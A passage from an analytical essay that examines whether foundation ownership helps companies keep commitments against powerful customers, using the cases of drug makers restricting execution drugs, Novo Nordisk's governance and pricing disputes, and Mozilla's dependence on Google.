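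Wiinberg said the company "can't make guarantees". Its controls could not take back the drug prisons had already bought, and a buyer with a medical licence could lie on the form. *Danes restrict US use of death penalty drug* (Olsen and Bluestein) reported that several states had stockpiles. Executions with pentobarbital became more frequent. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't?* (Buhmann, 2012) cites a campaign blog that counted the 36th in mid-November 2011. If that count and the earlier figure of 15 are both about right, the rate rose from a little over two a month before the controls to between four and five a month after.

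That is what one would expect while stockpiles lasted and more states were switching to the drug. The controls took about two years to have an effect. Texas's supply expired in September 2013, and the state then went to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order. Scientific American's *Bid to Use Common Anesthetic for Executions Threatens U.S. Patients* reported that Florida ran out and used a different sedative that October.

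By then Lundbeck no longer owned the product. In December 2011 it sold Nembutal and several other drugs to Akorn, a listed American company, and announced that Akorn would continue the drop-ship programme. This is a rare example of a safety term passing to a different kind of owner. Texas would hardly have turned to compounding pharmacies if Akorn had been willing to sell, so the term seems to have survived at least its first two years under Akorn. Akorn had little reason to drop it because prisons spent so little on the drug.

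### Fresenius Kabi, Mylan and Pfizer

Fresenius Kabi belongs to a listed German group whose largest shareholder is a foundation. It was the leading maker of propofol, an anaesthetic that American hospitals and clinics give about 50 million times a year. In August 2012 it cut the number of American distributors of its propofol to 14 and forbade them to sell it to prison departments, according to KBIA (2013). The next month a distributor in Louisiana sent Missouri's prisons a carton of 20 vials by mistake. Fresenius Kabi stopped supplying that distributor from November until mid-March, according to CHEManager (2013).

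Missouri kept the 20 vials for about a year and planned to use propofol in an execution on October 23, 2013. Two weeks before that date, it agreed to return them. The state still had propofol from American plants, but Fresenius Kabi warned that even an execution with the American product could lead the European Union to restrict exports, according to Black America Web (2013). European plants made about 90% of the drug, so using it in an execution threatened anaesthesia for millions of patients and most of the company's American propofol business. On October 11 Governor Jay Nixon called off the use of propofol. Fresenius Kabi (2013) thanked him in a statement that also said it "takes no position on capital punishment", which shows little sign of a foundation's moral purpose.

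Mylan and Pfizer were ordinary listed companies. In 2014 an investment firm sold $70 million of Mylan shares because Mylan could not guarantee that its products would stay out of execution chambers. Lain writes that Mylan can now guarantee this. Pfizer was the last major manufacturer to adopt distribution controls, in May 2016. Without them, it would have been the only major manufacturer left for campaigners to target.

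| Firm | Ownership | What it did | Main known pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospira | Listed company | Stopped making thiopental, January 2011 | Italian licensing condition and threat of liability |
| Lundbeck | Majority held by a foundation | Restricted pentobarbital, July 2011 | Campaigners, doctors, a pension fund |
| Fresenius Kabi | Listed group, foundation as largest shareholder | Barred propofol sales to prisons, August 2012 | Fear of European export limits |
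| Mylan | Listed company | Adopted controls after 2014 | Investors |
| Pfizer | Listed company | Adopted controls, May 2016 | Concern for reputation, after its competitors had acted |

### What explains the refusals

Companies with quite different owners ended up with much the same safety term. Low revenue from sales for executions made distribution controls affordable, but it doesn't explain why companies adopted them when they did, because refusing had been just as cheap for years. Abbott Laboratories asked state prison departments in 2001 not to use its thiopental in executions, yet Lain describes how drug companies' slack distribution went on letting states buy what they needed. Writing a letter costs nothing, whereas reviewing every order takes staff and annoys distributors.

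Gibson and Lain (2015) argue in *Death Penalty Drugs and the International Moral Marketplace* that European governments were the true "change agents" behind the shortage of execution drugs, although the industry's own norms seem at first to have caused it. Their account fits Hospira and Fresenius Kabi very well. In December 2011 the EU extended its export controls to drugs that could be used in executions, requiring exporters to get permission before shipping them. Fresenius Kabi banned sales to prisons eight months later.

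This explanation fits Lundbeck less well. Scientific American attributed Lundbeck's decision to Danish and European human-rights laws, but Lundbeck made Nembutal in Kansas, and the Danish foreign minister said this prevented her from acting against the company, according to Newswakid's *Danes try to stop US using drug for death penalty* (2011). The EU's export rule came five months after Lundbeck introduced its controls. Gibson and Lain could reply that prisons came to depend on Lundbeck only because Italy had cut off Hospira, and that the shortage drew attention to every remaining supplier. That seems right, but it means governments caused the scrutiny without compelling Lundbeck to do anything.

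The risk to a company's main business explains more of the cases than export law does, because it includes damage to reputation. In terms of the endurance formula, these companies lost almost nothing by refusing, since their other buyers were hospitals and doctors, who were unlikely to leave over the refusal. They stood to lose more by supplying executions. Fresenius Kabi could have lost its exports to the United States, and Mylan did lose an investor. When another drug maker, Alvogen, sued Nevada in 2018, a court accepted that the use of its drug in an execution could reduce its sales and lead investors to sell their stakes.

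These cases are weak evidence on whether ownership protects a safety term that costs real money. A foundation-owned company and listed companies all kept their terms when that was the safer commercial choice. A proper test would need a supplier that earned a good part of its income from executions. Small pharmacies come closest, and some sold. Lain reports that Idaho officials chartered a plane and paid $15,000 in cash for drugs. That sum is trivial for Pfizer but could matter to a local pharmacy. State secrecy laws hide most of these sellers.

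### How states kept executing

No state seems to have retaliated beyond the contract, for example by dropping a company's other medicines from its hospitals. States mostly bypassed the companies instead.

Some states bought from less careful sellers. Missouri used a compounding pharmacy with 1,892 regulatory violations, and Arizona bought from a business that had two desks and a filing cabinet at the back of a London driving school. In 2012 the Swiss company Naari found that Nebraska had its thiopental and demanded it back. A middleman was supposed to send the drug to Africa for medical use, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Dealing with medicines misuse in execution by lethal injection*.

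By Lain's count, about half a dozen other states obtained the restricted products by deception over the past decade. An Ohio prison official told colleagues to say on the phone that they were calling from the Department of Mental Health. Arkansas used its medical director's licence to order from the distributor McKesson and had the drugs sent to a healthcare facility. Lundbeck's form would not have stopped that, because the company's review of orders only catches buyers that look like prisons.

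The companies went to court, with mixed results. McKesson won a restraining order in 2017, but the Arkansas Supreme Court vacated it and later lifted a second one. The state executed four prisoners in eight days with the disputed drugs. Alvogen did better in Nevada, where a judge found that the state had used "subterfuge" and barred it from using the company's drug in a planned execution. Nevada appealed, but the prisoner killed himself and the drugs expired before a higher court could settle the case.

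Fresenius Kabi sued Nebraska in August 2018, six days before the planned execution of Carey Dean Moore. Its contracts barred distributors from selling to prison departments, according to the Death Penalty Information Center (2018), and the company alleged that Nebraska had evaded this restriction. It feared damage to its reputation, investor relations and standing with American and European regulators. According to Courthouse News, Nebraska's lawyer replied that there was no evidence of such damage because the state had never disclosed where its drugs came from. The secrecy that protected the seller therefore also weakened Fresenius Kabi's case.

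The judge, Richard Kopf, let the execution go ahead even though Fresenius Kabi's contract term was clear. About 61% of Nebraskans had voted in 2016 to restore the death penalty, and he put the state's interest first, writing that a halt would "frustrate the will of the people" (DW's *Execution can go ahead despite drugmaker's opposition* (2018)). An appeals court agreed on August 13, and Nebraska executed Moore the next day. Fresenius Kabi, which had presented evidence that it made at least one of the four drugs, dropped the suit two weeks after the execution, the Associated Press (2018) reported.

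States also changed their laws. Within weeks of giving up propofol, Missouri chose another drug and rewrote its rules to hide the supplier, according to WBUR's *Missouri Hides Identity Of Execution Drug Supplier* (2013). In Arkansas, anyone who recklessly reveals which companies' drugs the state uses in executions can go to prison for up to six years. These laws work against the pressures that moved Lundbeck and Mylan, because investors and doctors can't object to sales they don't know about.

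### Keeping a term without preventing the use

A company upholds its safety term if it keeps refusing and enforces the refusal as well as it can, but whether the use is prevented depends on every other possible source. If a state approaches 20 suppliers and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 refuse is only 12%. If each has a 99% chance, it is still only 82%. Nebraska was able to execute Moore even though its prison director had admitted beforehand that the state had just one supplier left, according to Kelly (2018), in *Federal lethal injection lawsuit becomes a showdown over future Nebraska executions*.

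The customer can also switch to a different product. In October 2013 Florida substituted midazolam, a sedative that no state had used in an execution before. The prisoner, William Happ, was reportedly still blinking and moving his head minutes after the injection. In January 2024 Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas, which kills by depriving the prisoner of oxygen. One gas company's refusal would delay a state less than a drug maker's, because a drug maker may be the only licensed source of a drug, while nitrogen is an ordinary industrial product that makes up most of the air.

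Boynton (2025), in *The Surprising Cause of Increasingly Horrific Executions*, blames the new execution methods on opponents of the death penalty, who cut off the supply of drugs and left determined officials looking for alternatives. If she is right, a supplier that refuses on humane grounds can make the execution worse for the prisoner. Her argument is strong where a state had a well-tested drug and lost it. But states had other reasons to leave lethal injection, including bungled procedures and trouble finding prisoners' veins. Lain also cites autopsies suggesting that the older drugs caused severe suffering too. The shortage probably hastened the change to nitrogen without being its only cause.

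The refusals also delayed executions. Writing in February 2026, Lain describes more than a decade of delays and says some states still cannot get the drugs they need. In 2017 Arkansas planned seven executions in eleven days because its drugs were about to expire and it had no reliable supplier to replace them.

Even so, executions continue. Death Penalty News reported that Florida had scheduled two for late April 2026, as part of a marked increase in its use of the death penalty, and that Texas had planned a lethal injection for that spring. Fresenius Kabi's term protected the company's exports in Missouri, as intended, even though the state soon found another drug. Reprieve wanted to stop executions, but the same kind of term has only delayed them.

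## Novo Nordisk and the evidence on foundation ownership

Lundbeck gave up almost no revenue when it cut off American prisons, so its case cannot show how a foundation-controlled company treats a lucrative customer. Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, is a closer test because a foundation controls it and governments pay for many of its drugs. But its disputes with governments have been about prices rather than safety, so they can show how hard the company bargains but not whether it would give up sales to prevent a harmful use.

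### How the foundation controls the company

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all of Novo Holdings, an investment company with controlling stakes in Novo Nordisk and the enzyme maker Novonesis. The foundation's board elects the directors of Novo Holdings, which votes at Novo Nordisk's shareholder meetings.

Most of those votes come from a special class of stock. Each A share carries ten votes and each B share one, as Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* explains. Novo Holdings has all the A shares, and the foundation's articles forbid selling them. The B shares trade in Copenhagen and New York. At the end of 2024 Novo Holdings owned about 28.1% of the capital, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Ownership*, which gives roughly this split:

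| Shares | Part of the capital | Part of the votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A shares, all with Novo Holdings | 24% | 76% |
| B shares with Novo Holdings | 4% | 1% |
| B shares with everyone else | 72% | 23% |

This structure would let Novo Nordisk raise a lot of money without changing who controls it. The number of B shares could grow to about three times what it is now before the A shares alone fell to half the votes. The foundation has also decided to keep at least 25.5% of the capital. Issuing only about 10% more shares would take it below that level unless it bought some itself, and the foundation's board has to set money aside partly for that purpose. In the Delaware case of July 2026, by contrast, a single financing gave two investors nearly 85% of a company.

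The first object in the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association* is to provide "a stable basis for the commercial and research activities" of the companies it controls. Its other objects are charitable, and include medical research and hospital research on diabetes in Denmark. The Hempel Foundation's charter similarly puts its companies first. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has also written a charter for the companies themselves, which asks for useful products, competitive financial performance and continuous improvement on social and environmental matters. It does not name any use for which a company should refuse to supply its products.

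According to Philea's *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024), the Danish Business Authority reviews the registration of new foundations that own businesses and supervises them afterwards. The Novo Nordisk Foundation must also report each year on how far it complies with a national code of foundation governance, according to its *Board Competency Profile*. Since the Authority has no say in business decisions, its supervision could protect a safety commitment only if the founder had written it into the foundation's articles.

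### What the research measures

Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has led much of the research on foundation-owned companies such as Novo Nordisk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Thomsen and co-authors, uses Danish data to compare these companies with companies that have other owners. Foundations keep their companies for longer, and the companies replace managers less often, carry less debt and score higher on an index of long-term behaviour. The research project also found that foundation-owned companies live five times longer than others and do better in crises, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* (2015).

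A factor of five is very large. To illustrate with made-up rates, if ordinary companies closed at a steady 5% a year and foundation-owned companies at 1%, 13% of the first group and 67% of the second would still exist after 40 years. But founders usually hand a company to a foundation late in their own lives, after it has survived the years in which new businesses fail most often, so the comparison is fair only if the other companies had reached a similar age and size. A foundation that may not sell its shares also cannot lose the company to a takeover. If a takeover counts as the end of a company, part of the difference in survival follows directly from the charter's ban on selling.

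The evidence on profits is more modest. Takeovers of rivals may have inflated the good Danish results that Hansmann and Thomsen found. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* summarizes a study of 28 countries, which found that foundation-owned companies were financially competitive and scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than conventional companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) measures.

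Successful founders with a strong sense of purpose may be more likely to choose foundation ownership, and their companies might have been cautious, durable and well behaved under any owner. Hansmann and Thomsen argue that the advantage of a good start fades over the decades. Their argument is less convincing for conduct than for profits, because a board that picks its own successors can preserve a founder's culture for a long time.

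Some of the money for this research came from the owners it studies. Thomsen et al. disclosed grants from nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's and Lundbeck's, in *Corrigendum*, a correction to the 2018 paper. The grant agreement guaranteed the researchers scientific freedom, and there is no sign that the foundations influenced the results, but the researchers should have disclosed the grants from the start.

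None of these studies measures whether companies resist their customers. A company can earn a high ESG score without ever turning down a sale. The finding on debt is the most useful here, because debt shortens the time a firm can hold out. One firm in the earlier example lost 14.8 a year. Its yearly surplus covered 5 of that, and it drew the other 9.8 from reserves of 30, which would last about three years. Interest of 3 a year would raise the draw to 12.8 and shorten that time to about two years and four months, and the firm's lenders might not wait that long. The finding on managers is harder to interpret, because a secure job can help a chief executive refuse a customer more calmly but equally protects one who gives in to every customer.

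### Insulin in Greece

In 2010, during a debt crisis, the Greek government ordered drug makers to cut some prices by 25% from May 3. At the end of May, Novo Nordisk stopped selling its most modern insulins in Greece. More than 50,000 Greeks with diabetes used them, according to a BBC report relayed by Greek Reporter, and a campaign group called the withdrawal "brutal capitalist blackmail".

Lars Rebien Sørensen, then chief executive, said the price was "not acceptable" because it would have "a rub-off effect on the European price level" and on markets elsewhere, according to Pharmafile's *Novo withdraws insulins in Greece price protest* (2010). Many health systems look at foreign prices when they set their own. If Greece provided 1% of a company's sales, a 25% price cut there would cost the company 0.25% of its revenue. If countries providing another 40% of sales responded with 5% cuts, the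 company would lose a further 2%, eight times as much.

The dispute lasted about two weeks. CHEManager's *Novo Nordisk Says Accepts New Greek Insulin Prices* (2010) reported that Greece had issued new prices for 48 insulin products, effective June 14, and that Novo Nordisk had resumed supply. A company spokesman put the final cut at about 10%, according to Pharmafile's *Novo agrees price cut deal with Greece* (2010). Scrip's *Greece backs down on insulin prices* said the government had given way, while The Pharma Letter's *Novo Nordisk to resume modern insulin sales to Greece on better terms* (2010) said the company appeared to have done so. If the cut did go from 25% to 10%, the outcome favored Novo Nordisk.

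Novo Nordisk, a foundation-controlled company, defied a government that bought its products and took a good deal of public abuse for it. But it was protecting its revenue in larger markets, and a listed company with ordinary shareholders would have had the same reason to refuse. LEO Pharma, another Danish company, also withheld products from Greece. The foundation's charitable interest in diabetes did not stop Novo Nordisk from using the supply of insulin to bargain. An owner that lets managers ignore outside pressure can also make it harder for patients to influence them.

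### The American price agreement

Novo Nordisk conceded more to the United States. On November 6, 2025, it agreed with the Trump administration to lower the prices of its diabetes drug Ozempic and of Wegovy. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) put the old monthly prices at $1,000 for Ozempic and $1,350 for Wegovy. Patients who bought through TrumpRx, the government's channel for direct purchases, would pay $350. The price for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, fell to $245.

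In return, Medicare would cover the company's drugs for obesity for the first time, and the company expected a three-year exemption from tariffs. Novo Nordisk (2025) estimated that the deal would reduce its global sales growth in 2026 by a "low single-digit" number of percentage points, each worth about DKK 3 billion at 2025 sales.

The government was also already negotiating, under an earlier law, what Medicare would pay from 2027. Later that month it announced a 71% discount from the list price, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare Negotiates 71% Discount on Novo’s Ozempic, Wegovy* (2025). Refusing the November deal would not have preserved the old Medicare price, and it might have left the company facing the tariffs, which an ordinary customer could not have threatened.

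Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk's listed American rival, made a similar deal on the same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lilly, Novo to Lower Obesity Drug Prices in Trump Deal* (2025). The two companies have different owners but responded to the same government in much the same way, so foundation control made no visible difference. The comparison helps to separate ownership from other causes, but it is only one pair, and each company had a strong reason not to let the other reach Medicare's patients first.

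Novo Nordisk compromised because it expected to do better with the deal than without it, not because it was short of money. Its operating profit in 2025 was 41% of its sales, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025*, so it could have lost two-fifths of its revenue without making an operating loss, even if its costs had stayed the same. A company that profitable can afford to refuse almost any single customer, whoever owns it.

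### The foundation replaces the board

When the company signed the American deal, most of its board was about to leave. On May 16, 2025, after talks with the foundation, the board had announced that it would replace the chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen. Sørensen, who had led the company during the Greek dispute and now chaired the foundation, joined the board as an observer. Mike Doustdar took over as chief executive in August, and the company announced 9,000 job cuts in September.

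The foundation then asked for a new board. The existing directors offered to add a few people with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted a much larger change. On October 21 the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced that they would leave. They were seven of the eight directors elected by shareholders (employees elect four more). Novo Nordisk (2025) said the board had taken into account the foundation's "control of the majority of votes".

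An extraordinary shareholder meeting on November 14 elected Sørensen as chair, 24 days after the announcement. The foundation did not need any other shareholder's vote. It could have waited for the annual meeting in March, but it argued that the company's market was moving too fast (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025).

The foundation replaced the board for commercial reasons. Sørensen told investors that the old board had been "too slow in recognizing" how the American market was changing, according to BioSpace's *Novo Foundation Replaces Pharma's Board, Revealing Deep Divisions Over Leadership*. Novo Nordisk had lost ground to Eli Lilly and to pharmacies selling cheap copies of its drugs, and its shares had fallen 36% that year. Sørensen also called the job cuts a "huge failure", BioPharma Dive reported. None of these complaints was about product safety or how customers used the products.

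When an analyst described the change as "a bit of a coup", Sørensen objected that the directors had chosen to resign and that the foundation would have liked more time to prepare. Nobody voted them out, but directors who disagree with the holder of 77% of the votes know they would lose a vote, so it seems fair to say that the foundation forced them out.

The foundation also set aside its own policy of keeping the company at arm's length, with a chair independent of the foundation. According to its annual report, Sørensen's two roles are "not in accordance with" the group's governance principles, and he will stay for no more than two to three years. Of the five directors elected by shareholders after the November meeting, three held senior posts in the foundation's group: Sørensen, the chief executive of Novo Holdings and the chair of Novonesis. The foundation could suspend the arm's-length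 principle when the company was in trouble because it was only a policy. It kept to its duty to hold a majority of the votes, which is in the articles. A safety term that exists only as a policy could be suspended in the same way as the arm's-length principle.

Foundation control therefore protects directors from the other shareholders but not from the foundation. If a company's managers dropped a safety term that the foundation cared about, the foundation could replace the board within a month and have the term restored. It could replace the board just as quickly if it thought a safety term was slowing growth too much.

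The company has since done better. In November 2026 it forecast that adjusted sales for the year would be between 2% lower and 2% higher at constant exchange rates, after earlier warning of a fall of up to 6%, according to Morningstar's *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues* (2026). The new pill helped, and because drugs take years to develop, the new board is not responsible for all of the improvement.

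The foundation also had money at stake. In 2025, dividends from Novo Nordisk and Novonesis provided DKK 15 billion of Novo Holdings' DKK 21 billion in income and investment returns, according to Novo Holdings (2026). Novo Nordisk also suspended the share buyback through which Novo Holdings had earned another DKK 10 billion the year before. Novo Holdings' assets under management fell from DKK 1,060 billion to DKK 694 billion, mostly because Novo Nordisk's share price dropped.

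Even so, the foundation could manage for a long time without the company's dividends. Novo Holdings has DKK 238 billion in other investments, which would cover grants at the 2025 rate of DKK 7.7 billion a year for about 31 years even if the investments earned nothing. Losing one Novo Nordisk customer would hardly affect the grants, so the foundation could back a board that refused a large customer. Whether it would depends on how its directors read a charter that puts the company's stability first.

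The people who run such foundations often come from the industry they oversee. Sørensen was Novo Nordisk's chief executive for 16 years. According to B.T.'s *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden* (2026), the Lundbeck Foundation, which still has a significant stake in Lundbeck, named Novo Nordisk's outgoing finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, as its next director in November 2026. Such leaders know the business well, and they probably judge a lost customer much as the company's managers would.

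## Mozilla and its dependence on Google

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's company could lose almost any single customer with little effect. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, also belongs to a non-profit foundation, but for about twenty years most of its money has come from Google. Google makes most of its money from advertising, much of which relies on data about what people do online, while Mozilla promises its users privacy. Mozilla therefore comes close to isolating the effect of dependence on one customer, because its owner has a public purpose and no shareholders to satisfy, yet the company can't easily do without Google.

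### A charity that lives on search royalties

The Mozilla Foundation "owns and controls" a group of businesses, according to Mozilla's *State of Mozilla 2025*. These include Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox, and the much smaller MZLA Technologies, which makes the email program Thunderbird. The US limit on private foundations' business holdings doesn't apply to the Mozilla Foundation, because it files its tax return as a public charity.

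Mozilla reported that the Foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from the businesses in 2023 and $7.8 million in donations and grants, so the businesses supplied about 70% of the two combined. If the Foundation's directors ordered a change to Firefox that drove Google away, they would also cut the Foundation's charitable budget.

Google pays to be Firefox's default search engine, which handles searches unless the user picks another. Google usually pays its partners a percentage of the advertising revenue from searches that arrive through the default, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) in the government's antitrust case against Google. Its payments to all partners totaled more than $26 billion in 2021. Mozilla's entire Firefox-related income in 2024, $658.5 million, would be about 2.5% of that sum, so Mozilla depends on the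 deal far more than Google does.

Mozilla gets most of its revenue from Google, though estimates of the share differ a little. Briefly's *Mozilla Firefox could be collateral damage in Google's antitrust battle* reports that Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in May 2025 that Firefox generates about 90% of Mozilla's revenue and that about 85% of this comes from Google. Together, these figures imply that Google provides about 77% of the total. Wikipedia's article *Mozilla Corporation* puts Google's share of the Corporation's revenue at 86% in 2024 and 85% in 2006, when revenue was only $66.8 million. If those figures are right, Mozilla's other income grew from about $10 million to roughly $90 million, but Google's payments grew just as fast.

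Mozilla has about $1.4 billion in reserves and no debt, and it planned to spend about $650 million in 2026. The endurance formula roughly estimates how long Mozilla could last without Google. The table assumes that revenue would match spending if Google kept paying, that Google supplies 85% of that revenue, and that the reserves earn nothing.

| What happens | Yearly shortfall | Reserves last |
| --- | --- | --- |
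| Google's payments stop and Mozilla cuts nothing | $550m | 2.5 years |
| Another search engine pays half as much | $275m | 5 years |
| Google's payments stop and Mozilla halves its spending | $230m | 6 years |

That is a respectable reserve, though smaller than the Guardian's endowment, and foundation ownership probably helped Mozilla build it, as trust ownership helped the Guardian. But Mozilla's assets have grown by $620 million since 2020, so it almost certainly had much less to fall back on when it made its first big decision about advertisers.

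### The cookie patch of 2013

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Third-party cookies come from companies other than the site's owner, often advertising firms, which use them to recognize the same person on many sites. In February 2013, The Verge (2013) reported that Firefox would start blocking such cookies by default, using a patch by Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford law student. The patch would prevent a company from setting a cookie in the browser of someone who had never visited its site. Apple's Safari had done much the same for years.

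Advertisers were furious, and the general counsel of their trade group, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, called the plan a "nuclear first" strike, according to Dark Reading's *Firefox Advances Do Not Track Technology*. Mozilla had promoted the plan for months, as Threatpost noted, but in May it postponed it to measure the effect on real websites. A spokesperson said in AdExchanger's *Mozilla Delays Blocking Third-Party Cookies* that Mozilla had been "actively gathering input from users and stakeholders across the digital media ecosystem".

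In June, Mozilla's technology chief, Brendan Eich, announced that the patch would stay in a test version of Firefox while Mozilla worked with the Cookie Clearinghouse, a new Stanford project. Eich (2013), in *The Cookie Clearinghouse*, argued that checking only whether someone had visited a site let some trackers through and blocked some harmless sites. Safari users who ran into a wrongly blocked site were usually told to turn the blocking off, and many apparently never turned it back on. Eich thought the only credible alternative was a central service with one list of sites to block and another of sites to allow. By November that effort had stalled too, and Mozilla would not commit to adopting its results, the San Francisco Chronicle reported in *Firefox cookie blocking effort delayed again, as Mozilla commitment wavers* (2013).

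The record shows that advertisers objected and that Mozilla consulted the industry and then delayed. It also includes a plausible technical reason for the delay. It is only a suspicion that Google asked for the delay or that Mozilla feared Google's reaction. The suspicion rests on motive, since Google was Mozilla's biggest customer and ran a large advertising network, and Mozilla would be selling the default search position again the next year.

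The motive is weaker than it looks. If Google paid Mozilla a share of the revenue from search advertising, blocking third-party cookies would barely have affected those payments, because search ads depend mostly on what the person has just typed. The cookies mattered more to Google's business of placing ads on other websites. To protect that business, Google would have had to threaten the search contract over something unrelated to search. Mayer's rule also restricted Google less than most of its rivals. Anyone who used Firefox's default search had visited google.com, so Google could have kept setting cookies from that address, though not from the separate address of DoubleClick, its advertising network.

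Apple was also taking Google's money to make it the default search engine in Safari, and it blocked the cookies anyway, so taking the money evidently doesn't stop a browser maker from protecting privacy. But Apple makes most of its money from devices and could have survived a dispute with Google, so its example doesn't show whether dependence made Mozilla more cautious. Apple may also have been more willing to break a few websites.

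### Tracking protection in 2019

In 2019 Mozilla turned on tracking protection by default, so Firefox now blocks cookies from companies on a list of known trackers. This is close to what Eich had said was needed, which supports his technical explanation for the delay, although six years is a long time for a change of this kind.

Between 2014 and 2017, Yahoo rather than Google paid to be Firefox's default search engine in the United States. Mozilla started blocking trackers for all users two years after it went back to Google. This timing is some evidence against the view that fear of Google was the main obstacle, because Mozilla would then have had more reason to start during the Yahoo years. Yahoo also sold targeted advertising, so Mozilla still had a conflict of interest in those years, but with a customer that had less power over it.

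Some critics suspect that browsers' tracking rules contain exemptions for Google. Outsiders can check this in Firefox because Mozilla publishes its code. Anyone who alleges a special exemption should be able to point to the line of code or the missing entry on the list, and without that the charge remains a suspicion. A general rule that happens to suit Google is harder to judge. Mayer's rule, for example, favored companies whose sites people visit directly, which could have suited Google without anyone intending it to.

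Mozilla's largest concession on privacy is that Firefox sends people's searches to Google by default because Google pays for it. Google stores 18 months of a user's search history unless the user changes the setting, according to the court's 2024 opinion. Mozilla can fairly answer that most of its users want Google and that anyone can choose another search engine. But the court also found that many people stick with the default, which is why it is worth so much money.

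### Three years with Yahoo

Mozilla once changed customers, when it made Yahoo its default search engine in 2014. It later said it did this "in an effort to support search competition". The contract reportedly let Mozilla leave if Yahoo came under an owner it didn't want, and still collect payments. Such a clause can help a firm with one dominant customer more than a sympathetic shareholder would, because it replaces the lost income for a while.

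Mozilla says users found Yahoo's search results lacking after the switch, and that some changed the setting back to Google while others left Firefox. Mozilla returned to Google in 2017.

Mozilla told this story in 2025 while arguing that it should be allowed to keep Google's payments, so it had an interest in making the Yahoo years sound bad. Firefox had also been losing users to Google's Chrome browser before the switch, and some of the users who left would have done so anyway. Still, the basic account is believable. It means that Google's hold over Mozilla comes partly from Firefox's own users, which no change to Mozilla's ownership would alter, and it shows that Mozilla was willing to leave Google when another company made an acceptable offer.

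### Mozilla's part in the antitrust case

In August 2024 the court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through its contracts with browser makers. The Justice Department then proposed to ban payments for default placement and to make Google sell Chrome. Muhlheim testified during Google's defense. According to a court brief by Mozilla, a ban on payments would remove about 85% of its US revenue, and he called it an "existential threat". Mozilla feared a "downward spiral" in which less money would lead to a worse browser, fewer users and even less search revenue. The phrase comes from the later ruling, as quoted in Techdirt's *Judge Mehta’s Google Antitrust Remedies*.

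*State of Mozilla 2025* describes an organization "born to challenge a tech monopoly", but in court Mozilla asked to keep receiving money from Google, which had just lost a monopoly case. This request is the clearest documented effect of Mozilla's dependence on Google, because Mozilla itself gave lost revenue as the reason for it.

Mozilla may still be right. It is one of the few companies left that maintain a browser engine, the software that turns a website's code into a page on the screen. Firefox runs on Mozilla's engine, Gecko. Open Web Advocacy, a group that campaigns for browser competition, questioned whether it was worth killing Mozilla to take less than 1% off Google's market share, and discussed sparing Mozilla from a ban. The judge, Amit Mehta, had found in 2024 that Mozilla probably used Google's money to improve Firefox. But he thought Firefox's market share was too small for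 this to help competition much, according to the law firm Steptoe.

Mehta largely gave Mozilla what it wanted on September 2, 2025. The *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of the US District Court for the District of Columbia forbids exclusive contracts but lets Google keep paying for default placement, because banning payments would do "substantial—in some cases, crippling—" harm to Google's partners and others. Google can no longer make its payments conditional on a partner keeping the default for more than a year. This makes it easier for Mozilla to try another search engine but may also make its income less predictable. Mehta was "prepared to revisit a payment ban" if competition did not recover, according to Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*.

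The Justice Department appealed in a 144-page brief from late July 2026, according to Belfiore's *La justice américaine pourrait enfoncer un clou de plus dans le cercueil* (2026). The department accepts that Google may keep Chrome but asks the appeals court to overturn the refusal to ban payments and send the question back to Mehta. It argues that restoring competition in search must take priority over side effects in other markets, which would include the harm to Mozilla. Mozilla responded in August that it could have to "exit the browser and browser engine markets", as MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026) reported. Google has also appealed the monopoly finding. The department and Google asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

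### The search for other income

Mozilla has tried for years to earn money from sources other than Google, mainly subscriptions and its own advertising. Revenue from both fell in 2023, while spending rose by $71 million to $496 million, according to gHacks' *Firefox-maker Mozilla's boosted revenue significantly in 2023* (2024). When the court ruled against Google in 2024, Fortune (2024) expected critics to say that Mozilla hadn't done enough with Google's money to make Firefox stand out.

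Diversifying revenue is now one of Mozilla's formal goals. It planned to devote about a fifth of its 2026 spending to open-source AI, including investments in start-ups, and to launch a secure email hosting service, Thunderbird Pro. In August 2026 Firefox also added Startpage, a search engine that promises private searches, as a built-in option in five European countries. Firefox users had already been running more than a billion Startpage searches a year through add-ons, according to *Startpage wins built-in Firefox search slot in 5 European countries* (Rijo, 2026). Adding Startpage as an option doesn't threaten the default placement that Google pays for.

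Firefox's share of desktop browsing rose from 4.26% to 5.64% in the year to November 2026, according to *Latest desktop browser stats suggest Firefox is losing steam* (Cubbins, 2026). But more Firefox users means more Google searches, so this growth could make Mozilla richer while leaving it just as dependent on Google.

### Kept promises or avoided fights

One reading of this history is that the Mozilla Corporation kept its privacy commitments despite Google's money. It eventually blocked trackers by default while Google was its main customer, and it had once been prepared to leave Google. The other reading is that dependence on Google limited what Mozilla attempted. Google would not have needed to make threats if people at Mozilla already knew which ideas would endanger the contract. They might, for example, never have seriously proposed blocking search ads or making a private search engine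 the default.

The second reading is hard to refute because critics can blame Google when Mozilla doesn't adopt a measure and say Google didn't mind when it does. A test would have to name in advance a measure that would cost Google a lot, then check whether Mozilla considered it and why it said no.

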